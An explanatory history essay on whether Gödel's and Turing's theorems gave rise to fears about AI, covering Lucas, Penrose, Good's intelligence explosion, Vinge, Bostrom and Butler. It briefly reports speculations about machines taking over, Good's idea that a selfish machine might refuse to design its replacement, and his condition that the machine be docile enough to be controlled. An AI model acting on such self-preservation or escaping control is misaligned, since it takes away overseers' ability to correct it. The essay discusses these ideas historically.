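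Before 1959, a writer could have learned of Turing's prediction from a broadcast, from someone who had heard one, or from Turing himself, as the wartime colleagues who talked with him about thinking machines may have done. Everyone else had to rely on the article in *Mind*, which doesn't predict that machines will take control. It mentions the danger that man might lose his "commanding position" only as something people prefer not to think about.

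## Did Gödel's theorem count for or against thinking machines?

Turing answered the mathematical objection by arguing that an intelligent machine may make mistakes just as people do, but the debate continued. For decades, the best-known use of Gödel's theorem in arguments about computers was to deny that they could ever equal human minds. Gödel also hoped that they could not, but he did not think his theorem proved it.

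### Gödel's either/or

Gödel, in *Some basic theorems on the foundations of mathematics and their philosophical implications*, a lecture he gave at Brown University on 26 December 1951, argued that at least one of these statements must be true:

- the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics;
- there are absolutely unsolvable problems, which no proof that a human being could devise will ever settle.

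He meant problems about whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers. For example, the ancient Greeks could prove that x² = 2y² has no solution in positive whole numbers. An absolutely unsolvable problem might involve a much longer equation that also has no solution, although nobody could ever prove it.

Suppose that the mind does not surpass every machine. Then some machine can list exactly the arithmetical statements that people could ever prove. Gödel assumed that human mathematics is fundamentally consistent, so the machine's list is consistent too. By the incompleteness theorem, there is then a statement that the machine can neither prove nor refute. People cannot settle this statement either, because the machine can prove everything that they can.

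Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he did not claim to have proved it. According to Krajewski (2020), in *Humans, Machines, and Gödel*, a special issue of a Polish journal, he also agreed with Hilbert that mathematics has no unanswerable questions, and believed this independently of his theorem. The editor's preface to the same issue states that Gödel believed both statements, but Krajewski's account fits better with what Gödel later told the logician Hao Wang. In the lecture, Gödel allowed that a machine might match human mathematics, and said that people could then never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct. In 1972 he told Wang that someone might even discover such a machine by experience, without being able to prove what it was.

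Emil Post had reached a similar position by 1941. He first wrote that a machine would never give a complete logic, because once people had made the machine they could prove a theorem that it could not. On reflection he decided that this showed only that man cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking he can, not that man is not a machine. Few people could have learned from either man's caution, because Post's paper appeared only in 1965 and Gödel's lecture only in 1995.

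### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas was less cautious. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, wanted to free philosophy from a fear that he traced back to Newton's time, that science would show people to be automata without free will. His argument has six steps:

1. A machine starts from a finite number of assumptions and follows a finite number of rules. Everything it can assert therefore corresponds to the theorems of some formal system.
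2. A machine that is a complete model of a human mind must be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, the machine's system has a sentence G that the machine cannot produce as true.
4. A person who understands Gödel's proof can see that G is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of that person's mind.
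6. The same reasoning works against any machine that anyone proposes, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

An obvious response is to add G to the machine's axioms. Lucas replied that this makes a different machine, with an unprovable sentence of its own. A programmer could instead add a routine that produces G, then the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, and so on without end. But the routine is a finite rule, so Gödel's theorem still applies to the machine that contains it.

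Lucas compared the debate to a game. The "mechanist", who believes that minds are machines, has to name a machine, and Lucas then finds a sentence that it cannot produce. He claimed only to be different from each machine, not better than all of them together. This is a fair answer to Turing's remark that another machine may succeed where the first one failed, because if a person is a machine, they must be one particular machine.

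Krajewski proves that if Lucas plays the game by a fixed mechanical method that can answer every sound machine (one that asserts only truths), some of the method's answers must be false. If they were all true, a machine could list them, and that machine would be sound. The method would then have to answer it with a sentence that is not on the list, but the list already contains every answer the method gives.

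Lucas (2003), in *The Gödelian Argument*, a talk from 1996, denies that he uses a fixed method. Replying to I. J. Good on this point, he says that as the machines grow more elaborate, he will sometimes have to invent a new way of describing them, and that he is confident he can. He may be right, but his argument was supposed to prove that people can do something no mechanical method can, and here he assumes it.

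### Who knows that the machine is consistent?

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to step 4 when Lucas first explained the argument to him in a bar in Princeton. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true *if the system is consistent*. An inconsistent system proves everything, including G, which makes G false, because G amounts to the claim that the system has no proof of G. The machine can also prove that G is true if its system is consistent. The person can therefore establish G when the machine can't only by knowing that the machine is consistent.

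People may know that a simple system is consistent, but a machine that modelled a whole mind would be enormously complicated. Rucker (2020) points out in *A Note on the Lucas Argument* that watching such a machine behave sensibly would not be enough to show that it was consistent. You can share an office with someone for fifteen years, confident that their thinking is consistent, until one day they begin saying completely insane things. Logicians have had similar surprises with much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, worked for years on a system for arithmetic before Russell found a contradiction in it.

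Lucas replied in the 1961 paper that an inconsistent machine could not be a model of a mind, because it would assert anything. People do contradict themselves, he argued, but their contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies", and they give them up when they notice them. This describes people's behaviour reasonably well, but it does not prove that their thinking is free of contradictions nobody has noticed. Frege's contained one that he had missed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* adds that in some systems of logic a contradiction does not imply every conclusion, so an inconsistent machine need not assert everything.

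He also pointed out that a system can be proved consistent from outside, as Gentzen had done for ordinary arithmetic. But the principles used in such a proof must be consistent too. A mathematician can reason from outside the axioms of arithmetic, but it is hard to see how anyone could check the whole of his own mind from outside it.

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect*, a 1990 talk, Lucas (2003) shifts the burden to the mechanist with what he describes as a two-stage examination. He asks the mechanist whether the proposed machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent and fails the first stage. If it cannot, it must be consistent, because there is at least one sentence it does not prove. Lucas can then assert the Gödel sentence, and the machine fails the second stage.

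This is ingenious, but it works only if the mechanist knows the answer. Lucas tells a mechanist who does not know to find out, yet the mechanist's ignorance does not make it less likely that the machine matches a mind. If he vouches for the machine's consistency, the machine can use that information as well as Lucas can. Anyone could add "your system is consistent" to its input, and it would derive G immediately. Lucas would reply that the machine with this extra input is a different machine, but he too needed the mechanist to tell him that the original machine was consistent.

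### A program that nobody can identify

Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, makes the more general criticism that Gödel's theorem cannot refute a philosophical view by itself. It shows at most that several assumptions cannot all be true, and philosophers still have to argue about which to give up. Benacerraf suggests giving up Lucas's assumption that a person can find out which machine he is supposed to be. A person might be a consistent Turing machine without being able to identify his own program. People cannot normally work out which program a machine is running from its output alone.

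Benacerraf also complains that Lucas uses "prove" in two senses. Neither the machine nor Lucas can prove G from the machine's axioms. Lucas can argue informally that G is true, but a machine might be able to do that too. In *Satan stultified*, his 1968 reply, Lucas (2003) says that a machine produces everything by following its program, so its formal and informal arguments together are the output of one larger formal system, to which Gödel's theorem applies. This is a good reply, but it makes Putnam's objection harder to meet, because Lucas must now know that the larger system is consistent.

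Lucas's answer about the unknown program is weaker. He says Benacerraf has left mechanism without content, because the mechanist tells me that I am a machine and, when I ask which one, replies that I am myself. But a claim can have plenty of content even if nobody can fill in the details. A doctor may have good evidence that some virus caused an illness before anyone has identified the virus.

Lucas also charges Benacerraf with something like omega-inconsistency, for holding that I am one of the machines on a list even though, for each machine on the list, there is an argument that I am not that one. But each of these arguments requires me to know that the machine in question is consistent, and if I am one of the machines, I may not know this about the machine I am. So Benacerraf's position contains no contradiction.

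Krajewski illustrates this with imaginary robots that people send to the Moon. The robots start out simple, then reproduce, mutate and compete for many generations, until one is born, called Luke, with exactly the same mathematical abilities as Lucas. Nobody wrote Luke's program, and it is too intricate for anyone to understand. Lucas could say that Luke's Gödel sentence is true if Luke is consistent, but Luke could say the same about Lucas. Luke would probably also be convinced that he was better than any human mind. Gödel had allowed that such a machine might exist. It is less exotic than it sounds, because engineers can print out every number in a neural network they have trained and still not know which mathematical statements it will accept.

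### Penrose's version

Roger Penrose, a mathematician and physicist, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He based it on Turing's theorem about the halting problem, and he applied it to the whole community of mathematicians instead of one person. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that mathematicians recognise computations that never stop by using a program A. Given the number of a program and an input, A stops only if it has established that the program runs for ever on that input.
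2. Suppose also that A is sound, so that it is never wrong when it stops.
3. Consider what A does when it checks a program on that program's own number. This needs only one input, the number, so it is itself a program on the list of all programs. Call it program k.
4. Now let A check program k on the input k. This check is the same computation as program k running on k.
5. If the check stopped, A would have established that the same computation never stops. A would be wrong, and A is sound. So the check never stops.
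6. We have therefore found out that program k runs for ever on k, which A cannot establish.
7. So if mathematicians know that A is sound, they know something that A cannot tell them, and A is not the program they use.

Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" program. The word "knowably" leaves the same gap as Lucas's argument, because mathematicians might use a sound program without knowing that it is sound. Penrose thought this very unlikely, because mathematicians build their proofs from simple and obvious steps. He believed that a program too obscure for them to check "flies in the face of what mathematics is all about".

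Putnam replied in 1995 that Penrose had overlooked the possibility of a program that someone could write out in full but that would be too complicated to understand. Krajewski thinks Penrose was picturing a program made up of the methods mathematicians consciously use and teach. If the brain runs a program, it may be nothing like this. People recognise faces without knowing how they do it, and they may recognise a good proof in a similar way.

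In *Shadows of the Mind* Penrose also tried to avoid inspecting the program. Suppose I know that I am a certain formal system F. I also know that I am sound, so F must be sound. F stays sound if I add the true statement "I am F", so I know that the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system is true. The enlarged system contains only what I already know, so it ought to be able to prove this sentence too, but Gödel's theorem shows that it cannot. Penrose blames the contradiction on the supposition that I am F.

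The philosopher David Chalmers traced the contradiction in Penrose's argument to the claim that I know I am sound. He showed that this claim, together with a few modest assumptions about knowledge, leads to a contradiction whether or not the mind is a machine. The contradiction is therefore no reason to reject mechanism. Even if Chalmers were wrong, Penrose's argument as it stands would show only that I cannot *know* that I am F, as Gödel had already said in 1951.

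Other critics doubted that mathematicians are sound. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an example from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his argument concerns only truths that are "unassailable". This would help if mathematicians could always tell an unassailable truth from one they merely accept, but in 1885 many would presumably have believed, wrongly, that Kempe had proved his theorem.

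Penrose went on to suggest that consciousness depends on physics that no computer can imitate, perhaps quantum processes in tiny tubes inside brain cells. Krajewski, who sympathises with Penrose's view that mathematics needs insight, reports that most logicians reject the argument that led Penrose there, along with Lucas's. He also describes work by Peter Koellner, who wrote formal rules for reasoning about what people can know. Koellner could prove Gödel's either/or with these rules, but Lucas's and Penrose's arguments failed.

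### Machine mathematicians

Gödel's theorem has also encouraged a more practical doubt that computers would ever be much good at the creative parts of mathematics. In *Gödel's Proof* (1958), Nagel and Newman wrote that the structure and power of the human mind are far more complex and subtle than those of "any non-living machine yet envisaged". They were careful to write "yet", and progress in machines has since justified that caution.

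The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual competition for school pupils, sets six problems that take ingenuity more than knowledge. AlphaProof solved three of the six in 2024. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five, enough for a gold medal.

By 2026 AI systems had begun to find new mathematics as well as solve problems set for them, and some of their results came with proofs in Lean. A result without such a proof may contain a mistake that only a careful reader would find, and even a correct result may not be interesting. But there is now a great deal of evidence against the view that Gödel's theorem would prevent computers from doing advanced mathematics.

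Lucas did not expect this. In 1961 he wrote that people would be able to build machines that outdo human minds at particular tasks. He claimed only that each machine has at least one sentence that it cannot produce as true, and a list of theorems the machine has proved cannot show otherwise. If an AI system proved ten thousand new theorems, Lucas could still ask for its Gödel sentence. If its developers then added that sentence to the system, he could ask for the next one. Lean does not change this, because its rules form a formal system. If those rules are consistent, they leave some statement unsettled, however clever the person or machine using Lean is.

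The new systems do cast doubt on one of Lucas's supporting claims. He said that an inconsistent machine would assert anything, whereas a person merely makes mistakes. Language models sometimes contradict themselves, and the contradictions come from the program itself rather than from a malfunction in the computer. Yet they don't assert everything, and some of them are now very good at mathematics. A machine can therefore be inconsistent in Lucas's sense and still tell true statements from false ones quite well, as people do.

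### Can a theory descend from an objection to it?

Lucas and Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that machines cannot match human thought. If either had been right, the theorem would have weakened the first premise of AI risk, that machines can match it. In the popular story, however, fear of AI descends from the theorem.

An argument can still influence a tradition that has to answer it. Paley's examples of living things that fit their surroundings showed Darwin what he would have to explain without a designer. Similarly, the mathematical objection led Turing to say clearly in his papers that an intelligent machine would have to be fallible. Histories of AI should mention this influence, but it is not direct lineage, which requires the later idea to need the earlier one. Turing's case for thinking machines did not need Gödel's theorem. Without the theorem, he would have had one fewer objection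 to answer, and his case would have been easier to make.

A machine also doesn't have to share human mathematical insight to be dangerous. The inability Lucas found is very narrow, and he called it "rather niggling, even trivial". People have similar ones. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley asked Lucas to consider the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, and if he doesn't, everyone else can see that it is true. This inability doesn't show that Lucas is harmless. Similarly, a program could find the software flaws it needs to break into a hospital's computers without being able to recognise the truth of a sentence about its own axioms.

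Lucas even allowed that an artificial mind might be possible. He discussed Turing's comparison between a mind and an atomic pile, and accepted that a sufficiently complex machine might stop being predictable and begin to have "a mind of its own". Lucas wrote that it would then no longer be a machine in the sense that mattered to him, and people would have found a new way of creating minds. In 1996 he repeated that somebody might one day make such a mind out of silicon. Most fears about AI require only that such a mind be possible, whether or not it is called a machine.

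Penrose's view would be more reassuring if it were true. He regards mathematical insight as one case of a general understanding that computers lack, so a computer might also fail at other tasks that require understanding, such as carrying out a long plan in a changing world. That prediction would follow from his theory of the mind, not from Turing's theorem, and people can test it by giving computers long plans to carry out.

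## Where did the idea of an intelligence explosion come from?

Turing expected machines to surpass people because machines would not die and could sharpen each other's wits. Writers usually credit the further idea that machines would design better machines to the British statistician I. J. Good (1916–2009) and his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good had worked with Turing on German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. This makes him the strongest personal link between the mathematical logic of the 1930s and today's fears about AI, but the link is evidence of direct descent only if Good's idea drew on some of that logic.

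### What Good learned from Turing

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat writes that Turing and Good talked at Bletchley about computers, intelligent machines and an automatic chess player. Barrat is a filmmaker, not a historian, and he gets some details wrong (Good worked in Hut 8, not "Hut 18"). But Donald Michie, another young codebreaker, also remembered wartime conversations with Turing about machines that play chess and learn. As far as anyone knows, nobody took notes, so we can't tell whether Turing and Good ever discussed machines overtaking people.

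The written evidence is better. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) begins with Turing's 1950 article on whether a computer can think. Good says that the article disposed of many philosophical objections and probably encouraged some of the early work on machines that learn. Turing also wrote there that a machine could observe the results of its own behaviour and change its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. Good had therefore read about self-improving machines in Turing's article, so the idea did pass from Turing to Good. However, Good does not mention Turing's 1936 paper.

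Good also learned from Turing a method of weighing evidence. Suppose the odds against a guess about a cipher machine's settings are 1,000 to 1, and a certain clue is ten times as likely to turn up if the guess is right. Finding the clue reduces the odds to 100 to 1, and two more independent clues of the same strength make them even. Adding is easier than multiplying, so Turing used logarithms. The guess starts at −3, each clue adds 1, and three clues bring the total to 0, or even odds. He called the unit a ban. Good made this method the basis of his career, as he acknowledged once wartime secrecy had ended, and he used it again in the 1965 paper to explain how a brain might recall a memory from several clues. This piece of Turing's mathematics did reach the paper on the intelligence explosion, but it comes from probability theory and has nothing to do with computability.

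### Earlier versions

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report for IBM, Good (1959) described putting a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and said that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Barrat instead dates the idea to 1962, when Good gave the first talks on it. He reports that IBM asked Good in 1960 to evaluate the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's learning network, and that Good said in a 1996 interview that he wrote his later essay after looking into such networks. The networks may well have prompted that essay.

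The idea may be older still. In both 1962 and 1965, Good referred readers to his 1951 review of a book by Douglas Hartree, the physicist who had told *The Times* that computers can do only what their users instruct them to do. The review appeared seven years before Rosenblatt described the perceptron, and in the same year that Turing gave his two talks on thinking machines. Good and Turing were friends, and the date does not settle whether they influenced each other or were thinking along similar lines.

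In the 1959 report, Good also wrote that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". He thus briefly discussed machines whose aims conflict with ours, which Turing had not done. He needed no theorem for this, since anyone who hands a powerful assistant all the problems of science and technology has an obvious reason to care about its aims.

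The 1962 essay describes how the explosion might start. Good thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, but our ancestors had been human for only about a million of those years, so he expected the later steps to be mainly a matter of expense. After the lizard, people could build the equivalent of a baby and, for a little more money, a baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected medicine to advance enormously from one month to the next, and thought human scientists might be reduced to a minor role.

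Good also foresaw that a selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He wanted the United Nations to control a single machine eventually, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he thought the two would probably meet at a summit and decide to join together. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

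### The argument of 1965

The famous version takes up one paragraph. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
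5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are nearly true by definition. The small gap is that Good compares the machine with any one person, and thousands of people might have worked on its design. A machine that is a better engineer than anyone alive may still be worse than all those people together, but its owners could run many copies of it.

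The fourth step has a much larger gap. Suppose we can measure intelligence in percentages, and the first machine designs one 10% more intelligent than itself. If every later machine also manages 10%, the twenty-sixth will be nearly eleven times as intelligent as the first. But improvements may get harder to find. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, no machine will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Both series begin with a machine that designs a better machine, so the third step alone does not imply an explosion.

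Although Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, he had considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In the 1962 essay he called it "odds on" that it did not. In a note he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become impossible to organise, just as companies and countries can be too large. He preferred other explanations of why people are not more intelligent, but he did not claim to have proved anything.

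The argument also assumes that somebody can build the first machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. In 1965 Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the explosion. He argued that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could probably get ultraintelligence for twice the price. He acknowledged that this was a guess about engineering.

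Good's argument does not depend conceptually on either Gödel's theorem or Turing's. None of its five steps involves proof, formal systems or computability. If Gödel had been wrong and some formal system could settle every question of arithmetic, the argument would be just as strong. It does not need the universal machine either. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to consist largely of an artificial neural network, perhaps with millions of parts connected by tiny radio transmitters, and an ordinary computer to help it with the calculations. The argument would apply equally to a machine made of living tissue, as long as it was good at designing machines.

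He instead mentioned science fiction as a place where people had made the point before, and found it curious that they made it "so seldom" elsewhere. He added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

### Brain cells and library catalogues

The 1965 paper is more than fifty pages long, and nearly all of it is about how a brain, or a machine like one, could remember things and understand language. Good does not mention Gödel or Turing in the text or in his list of more than a hundred references. He does quote another colleague from Bletchley, Max Newman, who told him in 1946 that mathematicians might use a computer as "rough paper".

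Good's main source is Donald Hebb's theory of learning. As the connections between brain cells strengthen, the cells form a group, or "cell assembly", which tends to act as a unit for up to half a second. An assembly might represent a word or an idea. Good added that when an assembly breaks up, smaller parts of it stay active for perhaps ten seconds and help determine which assembly comes next.

He used the example of Alexander Aitken, a mathematician who could recite hundreds of digits of π. If Aitken's brain had one assembly for each digit, he could not recall the next digit from the last one alone, since 6 is followed by different digits in different places. But if parts of the last six assemblies are still active, together they can determine the next digit, such as the 5 that follows 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6.

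Good also treated meaning as a practical matter. If each thought could be expressed in a hundred ways, a brain that stored sentences would need 10,000 links (100 × 100) to connect two thoughts in every wording, while a brain that stored meanings would need only one. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would also have to handle meanings, because it would otherwise be far too expensive. He compared recalling a memory to finding a document in a library from a few index terms, and worked out the statistics at length.

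The paper contains a little logic. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell had defined the number 3 as the class of all classes with three members, and Good considered defining the meaning of a sentence similarly, as the class of all sentences equivalent to it. He rejected this as too unwieldy for a machine. He also suspected that scientific imagination requires something like ordinary language rather than formal logic. His reply to Lucas two years later shows that he could use logic well, so he chose to use little of it in this paper.

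### From survival to extinction

Good opened his 1965 paper by calling for an ultra-intelligent machine, not warning against one: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He did not say exactly what people needed saving from. Barrat suggests nuclear war and the other troubles of the 1960s, and points out that Good had already seen machines help defeat a mortal enemy.

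But Good also had doubts about the machine. He tried to put a value on it, starting from an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. An ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes", "although the sign is uncertain". In other words, it might do as much harm as he hoped it would do good. He mentioned that the human race might become redundant, and that the machine might feel pain.

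In 1998 Good won an award from the IEEE Computer Society and wrote a short third-person biography of himself for the occasion, but nobody read it out. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant of many years, later gave Barrat a copy. In it Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings.

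Good had written about the danger of extermination in 1959, but he later came to think it more likely, for a political reason. In 1962 he had imagined American and Russian machines making peace, whereas by 1998 he thought that rival countries would race to build them. No theorem played any part in his original hopes or in this change of mind.

### Programming the improvement of programs

Good did write about Gödel, but in a different debate. J. R. Lucas had argued that a person can always find a true sentence that a given machine cannot prove, so no machine is equal to a human mind. Good replied in *New Scientist* in 1965, but his reply contained a mistake, and he tried again in a short 1967 paper, *Human and Machine Logic*.

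The argument starts with a computer program F that prints the theorems of a consistent formal system, but never the system's Gödel sentence, G. A person can keep adding such sentences as axioms, making one stronger system after another. Good's first point was that finding these sentences is a routine operation, so a second program, C, can do it. Given F, program C produces G and a new program that can prove it. Lucas's victory over the machine is therefore "a hollow one", because a computer running C could do the same work he does.

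One program can even do the work of the whole infinite series. It can't finish printing the theorems of the original system before starting on the next one, because there is no last theorem. Instead it prints in a triangular pattern:

- the first theorem of the original system;
- the second theorem of the original system and the first of the next;
- the third theorem of the original system, the second of the next, and the first of the one after that.

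The program continues in the same way and eventually lists every theorem of every system in the series. But this program also corresponds to a formal system, which has its own Gödel sentence. Extending the series further requires numbers that come after all the whole numbers, the ordinals that Turing had used in his doctoral thesis. Good compared them to a line of gods all called Zeus, where each one made the one before, another Zeus made the whole infinite line, and someone must have made him too.

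Lucas had also got as far as the first infinite stage. Good thought the argument now depended on how far a person or a program can continue through the ordinals. At each stage they need a way to represent the new ordinal by whole numbers, and logicians describe the search for such representations as creative. Good accepted that description but denied that it meant the search could not be formalised. He believed that a sufficiently well-written program would get as far as any human being ever could. He rejected the objection that someone could always improve the program, because "the process for improving programs can presumably be programmed also". To have a case, an opponent would need to explain how to make the improvement, and a programmer could then program that method.

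Lucas agreed that a contest over which side was better would end in a draw, since each could always outdo the other's last move. But he repeated that he claimed only to differ from each particular machine, so a second machine's success could not help the first. This still leaves open how he could know that the machine is consistent.

Good returned to the subject in 1969 with a note called "Gödel's Theorem is a Red Herring". According to Douglas Hofstadter's summary in the bibliography of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Good maintained that Lucas's argument had nothing to do with Gödel's theorem, and that Lucas should have called his paper "Minds, Machines, and Transfinite Counting". Good had already said in 1967 that Lucas's side would have to base its case on such counting. So the man who named the intelligence explosion thought Gödel's theorem was a distraction even in the debate about minds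 and machines.

### A bridge from Gödel?

The sentence about programming the process for improving programs sounds very much like a description of an intelligence explosion. Good may have got the idea from Gödel's work, by seeing that a formal system grows stronger when sentences it could not prove are added as axioms.

The dates are against this, since Good wrote about the explosion by 1959 and Lucas's paper did not appear until 1961. Good could have been thinking about Gödel's theorem for years before that, but he mentions it in neither the 1962 essay nor the 1965 paper, even though he was arguing with Lucas in *New Scientist* in 1965. If one idea had led to the other, the 1965 paper would have been an obvious place to say so.

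The two processes also differ in what improves. Program C uses the same method at every stage and never gets better at it. The hundredth system can prove more than the first, but it is no better at finding Gödel sentences, because C finds them from outside the system. In an intelligence explosion, each new designer must be better at designing than the last. The added sentence also usually has no practical value. A chess program or a chip designer would gain nothing from an axiom that amounts to the claim that some system cannot prove it.

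So this is a resemblance, though an interesting one. Good used the same move against both Lucas and Bowden: if people can improve a machine, ask whether a machine could do the improving. If there was any influence between the two arguments, it may have gone from the explosion to the debate about Gödel, because Good had been thinking about machines as designers for at least six years before he answered Lucas. (Later researchers did build formal models of self-improving programs in which Gödel's theorems cause real difficulties.)

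### Von Neumann's "singularity"

Many writers also trace the idea of an intelligence explosion to John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In a tribute published in 1958, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/*x* does when *x* is 0.

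Von Neumann's remark was about technology in general, so it does not directly connect the foundations of mathematics to the fear of superhuman machines, even though he had worked on Hilbert's programme and was the first to understand Gödel. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularised the word "singularity", quotes Ulam's report of the remark in his 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity*. He comments that von Neumann still seems to have meant normal progress, not the creation of a superhuman intellect. Vinge considered the superhuman intellect essential to the idea, and he quotes Good on it.

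Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He thought Good had understood the runaway process but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

### How the argument reached today's readers

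From Vinge onwards, the spread of the idea is easy to document. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, says he took up the subject as a teenager after reading Vinge. In 2000 he co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2008 he debated the speed of an intelligence explosion with the economist Robin Hanson, and the institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is meant to sound like something going up in flames.) Both men argued from biology and economic history. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. He pointed out that a fairly small change in brains had separated humans from chimpanzees, with enormous results. Hanson expected many firms to make small improvements and copy them from each other, as they have in the past,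 so that no one project would get far ahead.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers, who had earlier found the flaw in Penrose's argument, gave a more careful version of the argument for an intelligence explosion. He credits the basic argument to Good and adds a premise that Good left out. This premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it, the 10% gain per generation could shrink. Chalmers thought the premise plausible but discussed several ways it might fail, including diminishing returns.

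The theory of computation did enter the discussion at this point, in an objection from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. He drew on the famous open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. For example, it is easy to check whether a proposed route through many cities is shorter than a given length, but nobody knows a fast way to find such a route in every case. Most experts believe that there isn't one. McDermott argued that, if they are right, the kind of steadily improvable method that Chalmers described cannot exist. Muehlhauser (2012) accepted that the experts are probably right but denied that this matters, because an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms human beings, who can't solve all such problems quickly either.

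Muehlhauser's answer is convincing and much like Turing's answer to the mathematical objection. A theorem about every case of a problem is little help in comparing two fallible problem-solvers. Here again, a result from the theory of computation was a reason to doubt the fear rather than a source of it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a much wider public in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage reproduced by the e-book service Bookmate, he introduces Good as the chief statistician of Turing's codebreaking team and suggests that Good may have been the first to state the scenario. He then quotes Good's 1965 paragraph, including the condition about docility. Bostrom mentions Turing there to describe Good's war service and does not say where Good got the idea, but a reader who sees Turing and the explosion in the same sentence could easily conclude that one led to the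 other.

Bostrom's own contribution was to turn Good's missing premise into a simple equation:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ difficulty

He used "effort" to mean the amount of skilled work that goes into making the system more intelligent, and "difficulty" to mean how hard each further gain is to achieve. At first all the effort comes from people. Once the system does most of the work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. If the difficulty stays the same, the system improves exponentially, like money earning compound interest. If the difficulty grows as fast as the effort, the system improves at a steady pace, and if the difficulty grows faster, progress slows.

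### A question of measurement

Bostrom's equation shows what someone would have to measure to find out whether Good was right. AI systems already help to improve AI. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to computer programs and automatic tests to select the changes that work. It found a faster way to do one of the calculations in training Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve was based on, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

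That is Good's third step on a very small scale, and AI systems have taken on more of this work since. It does not establish his fourth step. To keep an explosion going, a 1% saving would have to help researchers or machines find another saving at least as large, and then another. This is difficult partly because AI research requires enough chips and electricity to run experiments, as well as the intelligence to think of them, so a faster thinker may simply spend more time waiting for results.

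Gödel's and Turing's theorems do not show how this will turn out. They would apply both to a series of machines that stalled after a 21% gain in intelligence and to one that became nearly eleven times as intelligent, because the programs in both would leave some statements of arithmetic unproved and some halting questions unanswered.

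## What other origins do worries about machine intelligence have?

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* by Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later wrote *Erewhon*. The letter already contains much of the story people now tell about AI: machines improve faster than we do, they become our superiors, and by the time we object we can no longer do without them. It appeared 68 years before Gödel published his theorem.

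### Butler's machines

Butler compared the lever, which he took to be the ancestor of all machines, with the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world. Machines had made that advance in a tiny fraction of the time plants and animals had needed for theirs. Butler thought that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and he expected this power to be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race". He concluded that we are creating our own successors, and that man will become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

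Butler did not expect the machines to be cruel, because they would need people to feed them, mend them and help them reproduce. He thought they would probably treat us as well as we treat our livestock. He still called for "war to the death" against every machine, and argued that if anyone said this was impossible, that proved our servitude had begun. Butler's machines do not have to resist, because people already depend on them.

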